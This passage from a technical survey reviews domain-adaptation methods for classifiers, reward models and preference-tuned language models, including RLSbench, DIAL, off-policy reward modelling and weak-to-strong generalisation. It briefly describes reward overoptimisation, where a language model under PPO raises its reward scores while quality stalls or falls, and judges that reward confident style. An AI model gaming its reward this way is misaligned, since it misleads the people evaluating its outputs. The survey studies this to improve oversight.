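Qu and Xie's astronomy tasks are a better test because the target really is broad. In these tasks they also tried self-training. A teacher trained with targeted augmentation classified 67.5% of the target objects correctly, but a model trained on its pseudo-labels classified 65.2% correctly. In a second task, estimating each object's redshift (a measure of its distance), the typical error was 0.286 for the teacher and 0.289 after self-training. Pre-training on the same broad data and then fine-tuning in the standard way gave 67.8% and 0.277. With this target, self-training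 did not improve on the teacher, while pre-training was useful in both tasks.

### When label proportions change as well

Most adaptation benchmarks keep the proportions of the labels roughly the same in source and target. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) varied them, using 14 data sets of images, text and tables. It compared 13 methods on 560 pairs of source and target data, training more than 30,000 models.

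To create each target, they drew new label proportions at random around the original ones:

p_T ~ Dirichlet(α·p₀),

where p₀ holds the original proportions and a smaller α gives a more severe shift. With two equally common classes, the first class's share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points when α = 10 and 41 points when α = 0.5.

The methods often beat source-only training when proportions changed little or not at all. At α = 0.5, nearly all of them did worse than source-only training, and on images Noisy Student was the only exception. Earlier work had shown this weakness in DANN and its relatives, and Garg and colleagues also found it in self-training and test-time adaptation.

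Two corrections restored most methods. The first balances the data during training: sample the source classes equally, then sample target examples so that their pseudo-labels are equally common. The second adjusts the finished classifier to the estimated target proportions p̂_T:

f′(j) = p̂_T(j)·f(j) / Σ_k p̂_T(k)·f(k),

where f(j) is the probability that the classifier gives to class j. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives a request a 70% chance of being harmful, but only 10% of target requests are harmful. The corrected probability is 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 21%.

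The developer has to estimate the 10% without target labels, and one way is to use the classifier's error rates on held-out source data. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones in the source data, and 27% of all target requests. The harmful share q then satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.27, so q = 10%. This assumes that both rates stay the same in the target, which is doubtful when the target is broad. If the classifier flags half of the harmless target requests because they look unfamiliar, it flags 54% of all requests, and the same equation gives a harmful share of 49%.

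The shifts in Garg and colleagues' tests were mild enough for the estimates to help. Under large changes in proportions, the two corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points. When the proportions stayed the same, they changed accuracy by less than half a point. Older methods with these corrections also beat newer methods designed for changing proportions. Under severe shifts, the newer methods often did worse than source-only training.

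No method was best everywhere. With the corrections, FixMatch did best on images and a variant of DANN did best on tabular data. On text, the best overall choice was to train only on the labelled data and then adjust the model's output probabilities, using the unlabelled data only to estimate the label proportions. This agrees with the WILDS results on comments and reviews. The corrections would do little for a reward model, since preference pairs are already balanced.

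### What tuning with target labels does to the results

Adaptation methods have more settings than ordinary training, such as the weight on alignment, the confidence threshold and the stopping point, and researchers choose them in different ways. Garg and colleagues used held-out source accuracy to choose the learning rate, the regularisation and the stopping point, and took each method's own settings from published recommendations. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports that in most papers on recent methods, researchers instead used target accuracy to choose the final model.

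Choosing the setting with the highest target accuracy can make a useless method appear to beat the baseline. If the method's target accuracy is normally distributed across settings, with the same mean as the baseline and a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten settings will beat the baseline by about 3.1 points on average, and the best of 100 by about 5.0. Several of the gains reported for new methods are smaller than that.

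Garg and colleagues measured part of the effect by changing only the rule for when to stop training. This shifted accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, for all the methods. On text, the difference was about 2 points without their corrections and negligible with them.

Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, extended the comparison to 20 classical methods and three deep ones, on 51 shifts in images, text, biomedical signals and tables. They repeatedly split both the source and the target data, chose settings on one part and measured accuracy on another. Accuracy was clearly lower when they chose settings using scores that need no target labels than when they used target labels. Earlier benchmarks of deep methods on images and time series had also found much lower accuracy when tuning without target labels. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023)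 calls the situation a mini "replication crisis".

The WILDS protocol uses validation labels from outside the target, so researchers can measure how well each method handles a shift of the same kind without seeing the test answers. Even with these labels, most methods failed to beat the baseline. The reward-model developer would need preferences on some long answers to run a similar check.

ICON later beat the best previous method on seven of the eight WILDS data sets, by up to 2.4 points. But its developers picked whichever existing form of self-training had worked best on each data set, and switched self-training off on four where it worked badly. Someone with a new target wouldn't know which choice to make.

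*Tune it the Right Way* (2021) recommends that researchers report how they chose their settings and publish the code they used to choose them. It also acknowledges that some methods may be too hard to tune without a small set of target labels. Using such labels complicates a comparison, because the developer could also train on them.

### What larger pre-trained models have changed

The main results of WILDS 2.0 and RLSbench come from networks that are small by current standards, such as ResNet-50 and DistilBERT. Larger encoders have since raised the score on the wildlife dataset by more than any method that uses unlabelled images from the extra cameras. The 2021 update did not change the labelled data or metrics in WILDS, so the scores are directly comparable.

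Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a leaderboard compiled from published papers, ranks FLYP first with 46.0. FLYP fine-tunes a large CLIP model on the labelled photographs with the same kind of loss used to pre-train CLIP. Model Soups, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models, is second with 43.3. Source-only training of a large vision transformer scores 41.4, and Okapi scores 36.1. FLYP's score is higher than the 44.0 of Sagawa and colleagues' oracle, a ResNet-50 trained with labels from all the extra cameras. The leading entries date from 2022 and the newest from August 2023, so the list probably understates what current models can do.

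Large encoders still depend on the source labels. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) finds that CLIP does poorly on both the wildlife and the land-use images before fine-tuning and substantially better afterwards. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights worked best on the source test sets when the fine-tuned weights made up 80% to 90% of the average, but it improved target scores only to a limited extent. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that limiting how far fine-tuning changes the function the network computes also improves accuracy on new cameras and new countries, with four versions of CLIP. Both gains come from better fine-tuning, so they raise the source-only baseline.

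CLIP does well on the everyday objects of Office-Home without further training, as the comparison with COSMO showed. In *Unified modality separation* (2025), an older method that could request labels for 5% of the target images beat CLIP without further training by only one point (72.8% against 71.8%), though the best method reached 82.4%. The contrast with wildlife suggests that a pre-trained model helps most, and unlabelled data adds least, where the model's original data already covered the target.

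The benchmarks have changed less than the models. *Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) combines several large models but still tests them on Office-31, Office-Home, DomainNet and VisDA, none of which has a broad target.

A recent field test shows that labels from the right place can still matter a great deal. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) fine-tuned an existing wildlife model on labelled British photographs. The fine-tuned model identified the exact species in 88.8% of 20,212 images from outside its training distribution, compared with 56.5% for the original model and 59.0% for SpeciesNet, a model meant for use in many regions. Much of the gap reflects which species each model can name, because the original and fine-tuned models had almost the same macro F1 (0.855 and 0.850) in a like-for-like comparison. The test also differs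 from adaptation to broader data, because its target is narrower than the original training data.

Some evidence suggests that stronger encoders make unlabelled data more useful. In *VFM-UDA++*, Englert and Dubbelman (2025) trained models to label every pixel of a street scene, with labelled frames from a video game as the source and real streets as the target. Earlier methods had stopped improving when given more data. With a large pre-trained vision model, more data raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by a further 2.4 points. But the added data included labelled game images as well as unlabelled real ones, so the gain can't be credited to the unlabelled images alone.

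## Does adaptation work for reward models and preference-tuned language models?

Adaptation has made reward models more accurate in several small tests, but mostly where each unlabelled response had a close counterpart among the labelled ones. In the test most like the running example, which went from short arguments to full essays, using unlabelled essays was almost no better than improving the source-only training. Preference-tuned language models have shown much larger gains, but these came from copying a stronger model.

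### How DIAL works

DIAL, the method that Wu and Choudhury proposed, aligns features for a reward model much as DANN does for a classifier. A language model turns each prompt and response into features z. A reward head computes the score r(x, y) from them, and a critic computes a second number, c(z), which serves to estimate the Wasserstein distance between source and target features:

W = max over c of [average c(z) on the source − average c(z) on the target].

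The critic's output may change by at most one unit for each unit of distance between features. If all the source features sat at one point and all the target features at another point three units away, the best critic would score the source point exactly three higher. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw labelled comparisons from the source and unlabelled responses from the target, and compute features for all of them.
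2. Hold the language model fixed and train the critic to widen the gap between its average source and target scores. A penalty keeps its slope close to 1.
3. Hold the critic fixed and adjust the language model to shrink that gap.
4. Adjust the language model and the reward head to lower the usual preference loss on the source, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Wu and Choudhury gave the Wasserstein distance a weight of 0.01 relative to the preference loss. They took the approach from *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017). Shen, Qu and colleagues argue that once a domain classifier separates source from target perfectly, it gives the encoder almost no gradient, whereas the Wasserstein distance still provides one. On 12 transfers between types of Amazon review, the 2017 method averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for DANN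 and 77.8% for source-only training.

### Four tests on a small language model

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. Two of their baselines add a second task to the preference loss. One trains the model to write the preferred source responses, which needs no target data. The other trains it to predict the next word of the target text, as in UDALM. The first three rows of the table show accuracy, and the last shows the Pearson correlation with human scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

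| Source and target | Source preferences only | Also writing source responses | Also predicting target text | DIAL | Oracle with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal posts to informal ones | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten comparisons to the full data set | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Argument fragments to essays | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

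Averaged over the nine transfers in the first row, DIAL does as well as a model trained on labels in the target language. However, the conditions were close to ideal. Wu and Choudhury made the target data by machine-translating the Reddit questions and answers they used as the source. In the second test, they made the source data by having a larger model rewrite the original posts in formal language. Each labelled response therefore had a counterpart in the target data with the same meaning and the same correct preference, so features that don't depend on language or tone could match exactly without losing any information needed to predict the preference. The contracts and proofs in a log have no such counterparts among short answers.

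In the third test, the ten labelled comparisons came from the target itself. DIAL also trained on 130,000 unlabelled examples, which raised accuracy from 0.82, 0.86 and 0.85 to 0.85, 0.97 and 0.94 on three random choices of labels. The first gain is smaller than DIAL's standard error of 0.04, but the other two are clear. The unlabelled data probably helped by showing where the groups of good and bad responses lay. In Wu and Choudhury's feature plots, the source-only model's boundary separates the ten labelled examples but cuts through the rest of the data, while DIAL gathers the unlabelled examples around the labelled ones. The result is useful to a developer with very few labels, but it is semi-supervised learning with s = 1.

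The essay test is the closest to the running example. The source data are passages of roughly 10 to 100 words, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, and the target data are essays of 200 to 600 words. DIAL raised the Pearson correlation from 0.516 to 0.577, while the oracle reached 0.857, so DIAL closed about 18% of the gap. But the baseline that also learned to write the preferred source responses reached 0.567 without any essays, and the remaining difference of 0.010 is smaller than the variation between runs. The same baseline scored slightly higher than DIAL on rank correlation, at 0.562 against 0.556. The test therefore gives little evidence that the unlabelled essays themselves helped. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the essays were too different from the passages for alignment to work well.

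Training the model to predict the target text gave small gains in UDALM, but on the informal posts it did worse than source-only training, and much worse with ten labels. Wu and Choudhury think Gemma had already seen plenty of informal internet text, so more of it taught the model little about preferences.

### Equal numbers of good and bad responses

DIAL's critic compares individual responses rather than pairs, without using the raters' preferences, so it has the same weakness as DANN when label proportions differ. For example, 50% of the source responses might be good, compared with 80% of the target responses. If the features were aligned exactly, at least 30% of the target responses would be good ones with features typical of bad ones.

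Wu and Choudhury's tests largely avoid this problem. The translated posts, informal posts and safety data all came from preference data sets, where each comparison has one better response and one worse one, so source and target both contain 50% of each. For the essay test, they paired texts from neighbouring human score levels in both source and target, which also gives equal numbers of winners and losers. The source and target texts may still differ in overall quality, though, because the same essay can win one comparison and lose another.

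Unlabelled data from deployment would rarely have this balance. A typical log has one response to each request, and the share of good responses depends on the model that wrote them. A developer could sample two responses to each request and give both to the critic, but one might be excellent and the other merely good, whereas the raters compared good responses with bad ones.

The problem is worse for a safety classifier, because harmful requests can be far rarer in real use than in the labelled set. Exact alignment then produces many false alarms, as the earlier example showed. The same could happen with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. DIAL's test with ten labels used safety preferences, but its pairs were balanced, so this problem didn't arise.

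### The "not fruit" shortcut

A reward model can align the source and target domains and still learn the wrong rule. Wu and Choudhury studied this with a synthetic task where the model must pick the odd one out of five foods. A source list might contain four fruits and one vegetable. The rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" works on every such list, but fails on target lists that contain four vegetables and one item of another kind.

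The experiments covered all 20 transfers between five categories of food. Training only on the source category averaged 32% accuracy and DIAL averaged 56%, compared with 20% for guessing. DIAL improved accuracy on every transfer.

But Wu and Choudhury describe a case in which DIAL could fail. Suppose the task is to pick the odd one out, and each source list contains several fruits and one vegetable, while each target list contains several vegetables and one fruit. The model could align fruits and vegetables while keeping the rule "pick the item that is not a fruit", which is right on every source list and wrong on every target list.

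The proportions of right and wrong answers also matter here. With ordinary preference pairs, each source comparison would have a vegetable as the right answer and a fruit as the wrong one, and each target comparison would have the reverse. Half of the responses in both domains would then be fruits, so a feature that records only whether an item is a fruit would have the same distribution in both, and training against the critic would not discourage it. But in the food experiments, each list had four wrong answers and one right one. The source category made up 80% of the source answers and only about 5% of the target answers, so alignment discouraged the shortcut. This may explain part of DIAL's success on the task.

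Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data, which would make it harder to align the two domains by category. That could help if the variety breaks the link between the shortcut and the domain, but the developer would need to know which shortcut to look for.

### What DIAL's theorem leaves out

Wu and Choudhury also offer a guarantee. They define the error ε as the average probability that the reward model gives to the worse response, and state that

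ε_T ≤ ε_S + (K/2)·W₁(S, T).

K limits how fast the score r can change between inputs, and W₁(S, T) is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target inputs. The theorem can't be right as stated. It assumes nothing about the true reward, which determines the correct preferences, so it would contradict the impossibility results.

Suppose the source error is 2% and the second term is 8%, so the theorem limits the target error to 10%. The source is in English and the target in Korean, so no input occurs in both. If every correct preference in Korean were reversed, the English labels, the reward model and the distance between the inputs would stay the same, so the theorem would still give a limit of 10%. But if the target error was at most 10% before the reversal, it would be at least 90% afterward.

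The proof shows that σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) changes gradually as the prompt and the two responses change. However, this expression measures the error only when y is the response with the lower true reward and y′ the one with the higher. Two almost identical comparisons can have opposite winners, and then the error jumps between them even though r is smooth. Defining the distance over comparisons labelled with their winners would repair the proof, but measuring that distance would require target labels.

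Related theorems include the missing condition. For a classifier h, Shen and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K·W₁(S, T) + λ,

where λ is the combined source and target error of the best classifier whose output also changes gradually. If nearby source and target inputs have opposite labels, no such classifier can be right on both, so λ is large. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) discusses another bound with an extra term for the true labelling rule. This term disappears if the rule itself changes gradually from input to input. Either way, the guarantee needs an assumption about the target labels that unlabelled data can't confirm.

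DIAL also reduces a different distance from the one in its theorem. The theorem uses the distance between the English and Korean texts, which is fixed before training, while training brings their features closer together. A developer could restate the theorem for features, with K as the length of the linear reward head's weight vector, but the missing term would then depend on the encoder. A small distance at the end of training is no evidence that the preferences have carried over, as in the earlier example of two features that match equally well.

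### Keeping up with a changing language model

The responses that a reward model must score change during reinforcement learning, even if user requests stay the same. Developers often use an algorithm called PPO, which adjusts the language model to raise its scores. The language model's responses gradually become unlike those the raters compared. The scores may keep rising while the quality stops improving or falls, a problem known as overoptimisation.

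Wu and Choudhury tried DIAL on this problem with 227 prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. After each of 20 rounds of PPO, they sampled one new response per prompt and adapted the reward model to these unlabelled responses. The language model improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model.

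This is encouraging, but the fixed reward model is a weak comparison. DIAL trained its reward model further on the source preferences in every round, which may explain some of the gain. The share of good responses also changes as the language model improves, and exact alignment with a source split evenly between good and bad responses would then give some good responses features typical of bad ones. The small weight on alignment may have limited the harm.

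Reweighting is an alternative that needs no unlabelled responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a new reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current language model would be more likely to produce. If π₀ is the model that wrote the responses and π is the current one, the weight is

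w = [π(y⁺ | x)·π(y⁻ | x)] / [π₀(y⁺ | x)·π₀(y⁻ | x)].

Both models assign an exact probability to every response, so the developer can calculate the ratio instead of estimating it. The support condition holds formally because no response has zero probability, but reweighting still can't supply a kind of response the old data lacks. The formula also assumes the prompts come from the same distribution as before, so it doesn't help with new kinds of request.

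Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, both to label the data and to judge the results. They also tested a pseudo-labelling method, which samples responses from the current language model, labels them automatically and retrains the reward model on them. The table shows how often each trained model's answer beat the reference answer:

| Training | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 1B, chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat |
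|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reward model | 62.9% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Pseudo-labels on new responses | 57.1% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| Reweighting old labels once | 71.4% | 87.7% | 25.3% | 68.5% |

Pseudo-labelling did worse than ordinary PPO in three of the four tests. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for pseudo-labelling and wrote their own version, so the original might do better. Their version's results also varied widely between runs on Pythia's summaries, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points.

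Reweighting did best in all four tests, but only part of the improvement came from the weights. PPO normally penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues moved this reference point to the latest version of the model whenever they retrained the reward model. In a separate run on Pythia's summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5%. Adding one round of reweighting raised it to 68.6%, and a second round raised it to 71.7%.

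The weights were also nearly equal. Large ratios make training unstable, so each ratio was raised to the power 0.001. A comparison that had become a million times more likely would get only about 1.4% more weight. Results were similar with several other powers up to 0.03. This makes it doubtful that the method works mainly as the theory suggests, by correcting the distribution.

### Pre-training on unlabelled pairs of responses

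A reward model can also learn from unlabelled responses before it sees any preferences. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, train a language model to write two responses to each prompt, with the loss

L = −log π(y_a, y_b | x).

They then fine-tune it on labelled comparisons to pick the better response, "A" or "B". The first stage resembles continued pre-training, except that the model trains on two responses to the same prompt together and may learn how responses differ.

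Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRAM scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, than an ordinary reward model that outputs a score, and 5.1 points higher than a model trained only to answer "A" or "B". The second comparison is fairer, because Wang and colleagues found in a preliminary test that the A-or-B model already generalised better to RewardBench than the score-based model. The score-based model did better on data like its training set.

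The 5.1 points still don't isolate the value of unlabelled data, because GRAM also uses label smoothing, which trains the model towards 90% confidence in the labelled answer instead of 100%. Wang and colleagues found this critical. They also simulated unlabelled data by hiding the preferences in Unified-Feedback, the same collection that supplied the labelled comparisons. The result is promising for using a log of paired responses, but it doesn't show what happens when the log is much broader than the labelled data.

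### Pseudo-labels written by a larger model

Some methods tune a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for each comparison is

−log σ(β·[log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))]).

It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the original model π₀. The constant β controls how strongly the model has to separate them.

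Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared DPO with KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and ORPO combines imitation of the preferred response with a penalty on the rejected one. PPO and GRPO both train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning. GRPO scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

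They tested two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on two transfers. One went from summaries of informal Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and the other from answers about engineering to answers about cooking. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each output was better than a human-written reference. For Llama-3.1-8B on news summaries, the win rates were:

| Method | Source data only | Fine-tuning on both domains first | Pseudo-labelled target data |
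|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 58.1% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| PPO | 59.7% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

The models in the middle column trained on human-written summaries of news articles, so their adaptation wasn't strictly unsupervised. Those in the last column weren't given any such summaries to imitate. With pseudo-labels, the result for supervised fine-tuning rose from 36.07% to 83.37%, by far the largest gain from adaptation in any of these preference studies.

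However, the student model didn't produce these pseudo-labels. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, a model almost nine times as large, write candidate summaries of each article. They always marked the larger model's summary as preferred and the human reference as rejected, without comparing the two. Supervised fine-tuning simply taught the student to write like the larger model, which is distillation.

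The results on Reddit posts, the source domain, support this interpretation. After training only on the larger model's news summaries, the student won 95.7% of comparisons on Reddit posts, while a model trained on the Reddit data won 59.6%. Much of the gain therefore came from a better teacher rather than from information about news articles. A fairer test of whether the unlabelled articles helped would also train a student on the larger model's summaries of Reddit posts and test it on news.

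Supervised fine-tuning on 10% of the pseudo-labelled articles reached 83.7%, slightly more than fine-tuning on all of them. This suggests that the student mainly learned a general way of writing summaries, which doesn't take hundreds of thousands of examples.

The pseudo-preferences added little to this imitation. The five preference methods in the last column started from the fine-tuned student, which already had a win rate of 83.4%. None improved on that, and PPO lowered it by 22 points. In the other three combinations of base model and transfer, the best preference method beat fine-tuning alone by at most 1.8 points. A reward model trained on these pairs may learn to recognise the larger model's style instead of judging quality, since the larger model wrote every preferred summary.

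Gains were also smaller in other cases. With OLMo-3-7B, fine-tuning on pseudo-labels raised the win rate on news summaries from 39.0% to 70.5%. On cooking questions, it raised Llama's win rate from 60.1% to 76.0% but OLMo's only from 64.4% to 66.7%. The models already transferred well from engineering to cooking before this fine-tuning. The target domain did not contain the source domain in either the news or the cooking transfer.

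### What the judge rewards and what the student loses

The evaluation closely resembles the training data. The pseudo-labels rank a language model's summary above the human reference, and the win rate measures how often GPT-5-nano ranks the student's summary above the reference. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can favour certain styles, and they didn't run a large human evaluation. The student's win rate is 83%, but human readers might prefer its summaries less often.

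One of their examples shows how a judge can overlook what matters in a domain. A cook asks why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey. A model trained on engineering answers generates a reply about keeping the bird from sticking and stopping the fat from smoking or catching fire, with little about flavour. The reply from a model first fine-tuned on both engineering and cooking answers is about stock and gravy instead. Karouzos and colleagues report that the judge often rated both kinds of answer as similarly helpful, probably because both were confident and well organised.

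Pseudo-labelling also made the outputs much less varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means all the summaries have the same embedding. The score was 0.46 after source-only fine-tuning, 0.31 after fine-tuning on both domains and 0.07 after fine-tuning on pseudo-labels. Variety in wording fell from 0.86 to 0.51. With pseudo-labels, PPO and GRPO kept more variety in meaning, at 0.22 and 0.25.

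Reduced variety may be an advantage for factual summaries, because the outputs also contradicted each other less. It matters more if the developer wants varied writing or plans to sample pairs of responses for people to compare. When two responses have almost the same content, a rater's choice between them gives a reward model little to learn from.

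## Can labels on easy tasks and unlabelled hard tasks produce a model that is right on the hard ones?

Target data can be broader than the labelled data by including harder tasks. People can often label easy tasks reliably but not hard ones, and the model has to do both. In DIAL's test, aligning features closed little of the gap between short arguments and full essays. Language models have done much better on hard questions with definite answers, often after training on easy examples alone. The pre-trained model may already have been able to do the hard tasks, so it is difficult to tell whether adding them without labels helps.

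### Training on easy examples alone

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave the language model Llama-2-70b a few solved examples, either easy or hard, and then tested it on hard questions. They ranked difficulty by measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Their main result is the supervision gap recovered:

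SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

Each term is the model's accuracy after seeing easy examples, hard examples or none. If the three accuracies are 58%, 60% and 50%, easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points, or 80%. With up to ten examples in the prompt, the results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Questions and measure of difficulty | Tested on hard questions | Tested on all questions |
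|---|---|---|
| School science, by grade | 96% ± 10 | 100% ± 9 |
| Science and maths, high school or college | 97% ± 59 | 100% ± 27 |
| Trivia, by reasoning steps | 72% ± 93 | 87% ± 32 |
| Maths word problems, by reasoning steps | 79% ± 60 | 98% ± 39 |

The last column tests a broad target because it includes the easy questions too. Only the school science results are precise, and the gap there was small, since the model answered 85.9% of all questions correctly with no examples and 91.8% with ten examples of mixed difficulty.

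Larger jumps in difficulty worked less well. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade ones recovered 57%. Easy examples can still be better when the hard ones have unreliable labels. In one test, easy data with 10% of its labels wrong was at least as useful as hard data with 20% wrong.

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. They couldn't check whether the test questions had appeared in the pre-training data. They also used no unlabelled hard questions, so their results are a strong source-only baseline for methods that use them.

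### Adding hard questions without answers

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used unlabelled hard tasks as well as labelled easy ones. They took competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, and kept the solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Even without the hard questions, a 34-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the easy solutions solved 32.2% of a mixed test set, close to the 35.4% it solved when fine-tuned on solutions from all five levels.

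They also trained process reward models, which judge each step of a solution, on easy problems only. Weighting a vote among many sampled solutions by these models' scores beat a plain majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems. So the ability to judge solutions carried over better than the ability to write them. In a similar test on programming, a reward model trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 attempts at interview-level ones, which raised average accuracy from 14.5% for a single attempt to 25.8%. This is encouraging for developers who have labels only on simple comparisons.

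Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve a 7-billion-parameter model. On hard questions, the only reward came from the process reward model:

| Training | Questions used | Step scores used | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | Easy | No | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Repeated DPO | Easy | Yes | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Repeated DPO | All | Yes | 49.6% | 10.7% |
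| PPO | Easy | No | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO | All | Yes | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The two DPO rows differ only in the questions used, and adding the hard ones lowered accuracy on hard problems by more than five points. PPO's accuracy rose by 0.7 points, about two of the roughly 260 hard test problems, but the PPO run with hard questions also added step scores, so the gain can't be credited to the extra questions. The best result with unlabelled hard questions equals the best result without them. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by accuracy on a labelled validation set that included hard problems, which a developer with labels only on easy tasks wouldn't have.

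### Learning from a weaker teacher

A developer could instead ask an imperfect supervisor to label the hard tasks. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed this as a way to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. Their procedure has three steps:

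1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, as a ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR can overstate what the labels contributed. If the student would have scored 70% without any fine-tuning, 10 of those 12 points did not come from the labels. Hase and colleagues therefore use the strong model's score without fine-tuning as their baseline.

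With GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, the PGR was typically about 0.5 on 22 language tasks. It was only about 0.1 on the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where it almost never exceeded 0.2. An extra loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's, helped on language tasks. When the gap between teacher and student was largest, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though it didn't help on every task.

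The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On the preference data, when the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly finds in theory that the student's error depends mainly on the teacher's quality and how closely the student fits the teacher's labels.

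Weak-to-strong generalisation differs from UDA because the teacher labels every training input, so the difficulty is wrong labels rather than missing ones. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* contrasts this approach with training only on easy tasks, which may be safer when labels on hard tasks contain systematic errors.

Burns and colleagues ran one test of unlabelled text. Before training on the weak labels, the student learned to predict the words of the prompts and responses in the preference data, without seeing which responses people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. This result is some of the best evidence here that unlabelled examples help a reward model. However, people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the student may have learned from their quality.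 The text also came from the same data set as the test.

### When a student can correct its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a teacher that labels some inputs, often wrongly, and skips the rest. In the paper's example, the teacher labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it contains "horrible" more often, and skips it if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words could learn exactly this rule, and would then have to guess on the reviews the teacher skipped. A student that uses a pre-trained model's features can't easily separate a negative review containing an ironic "incredible" from other negative reviews, so labelling it correctly may be easier than copying the teacher's mistake.

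The theory makes this precise with a form of expansion, the condition that guaranteed gains from self-training. Let α be the teacher's error rate on the inputs of one class that it labels, and d the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher there. If the student gives similar inputs the same label, its true error on those inputs is at most

d + α·(1 − 3c/2),

where c measures how well similar inputs connect the teacher's right and wrong labels. With α = 20%, d = 20% and c = 0.9, the bound is 13%, so the student must have corrected some of its teacher's errors. With c = 0.5 the bound is 25%, and there is no such guarantee.

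A second theorem covers inputs that the teacher skipped. They need enough similar inputs among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. In the ideal case, the student's error on the skipped inputs is at most

(d − α)/(1 − 2α).

If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time and the student disagrees with it 26% of the time, the formula gives 0.06/0.6, or 10%. A student that was always right would still disagree with the teacher on 20% of the labelled inputs, so the formula counts only the other 6 points against a student. The theorem doesn't require the teacher to label any minimum share of the inputs, which helps when the target data is broad, but it guarantees nothing about a proof that has no similar input among the labelled ones.

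Lang and colleagues tested a linear classifier on pre-trained sentence features, and used paraphrases as the similar inputs:

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on reviews the teacher skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

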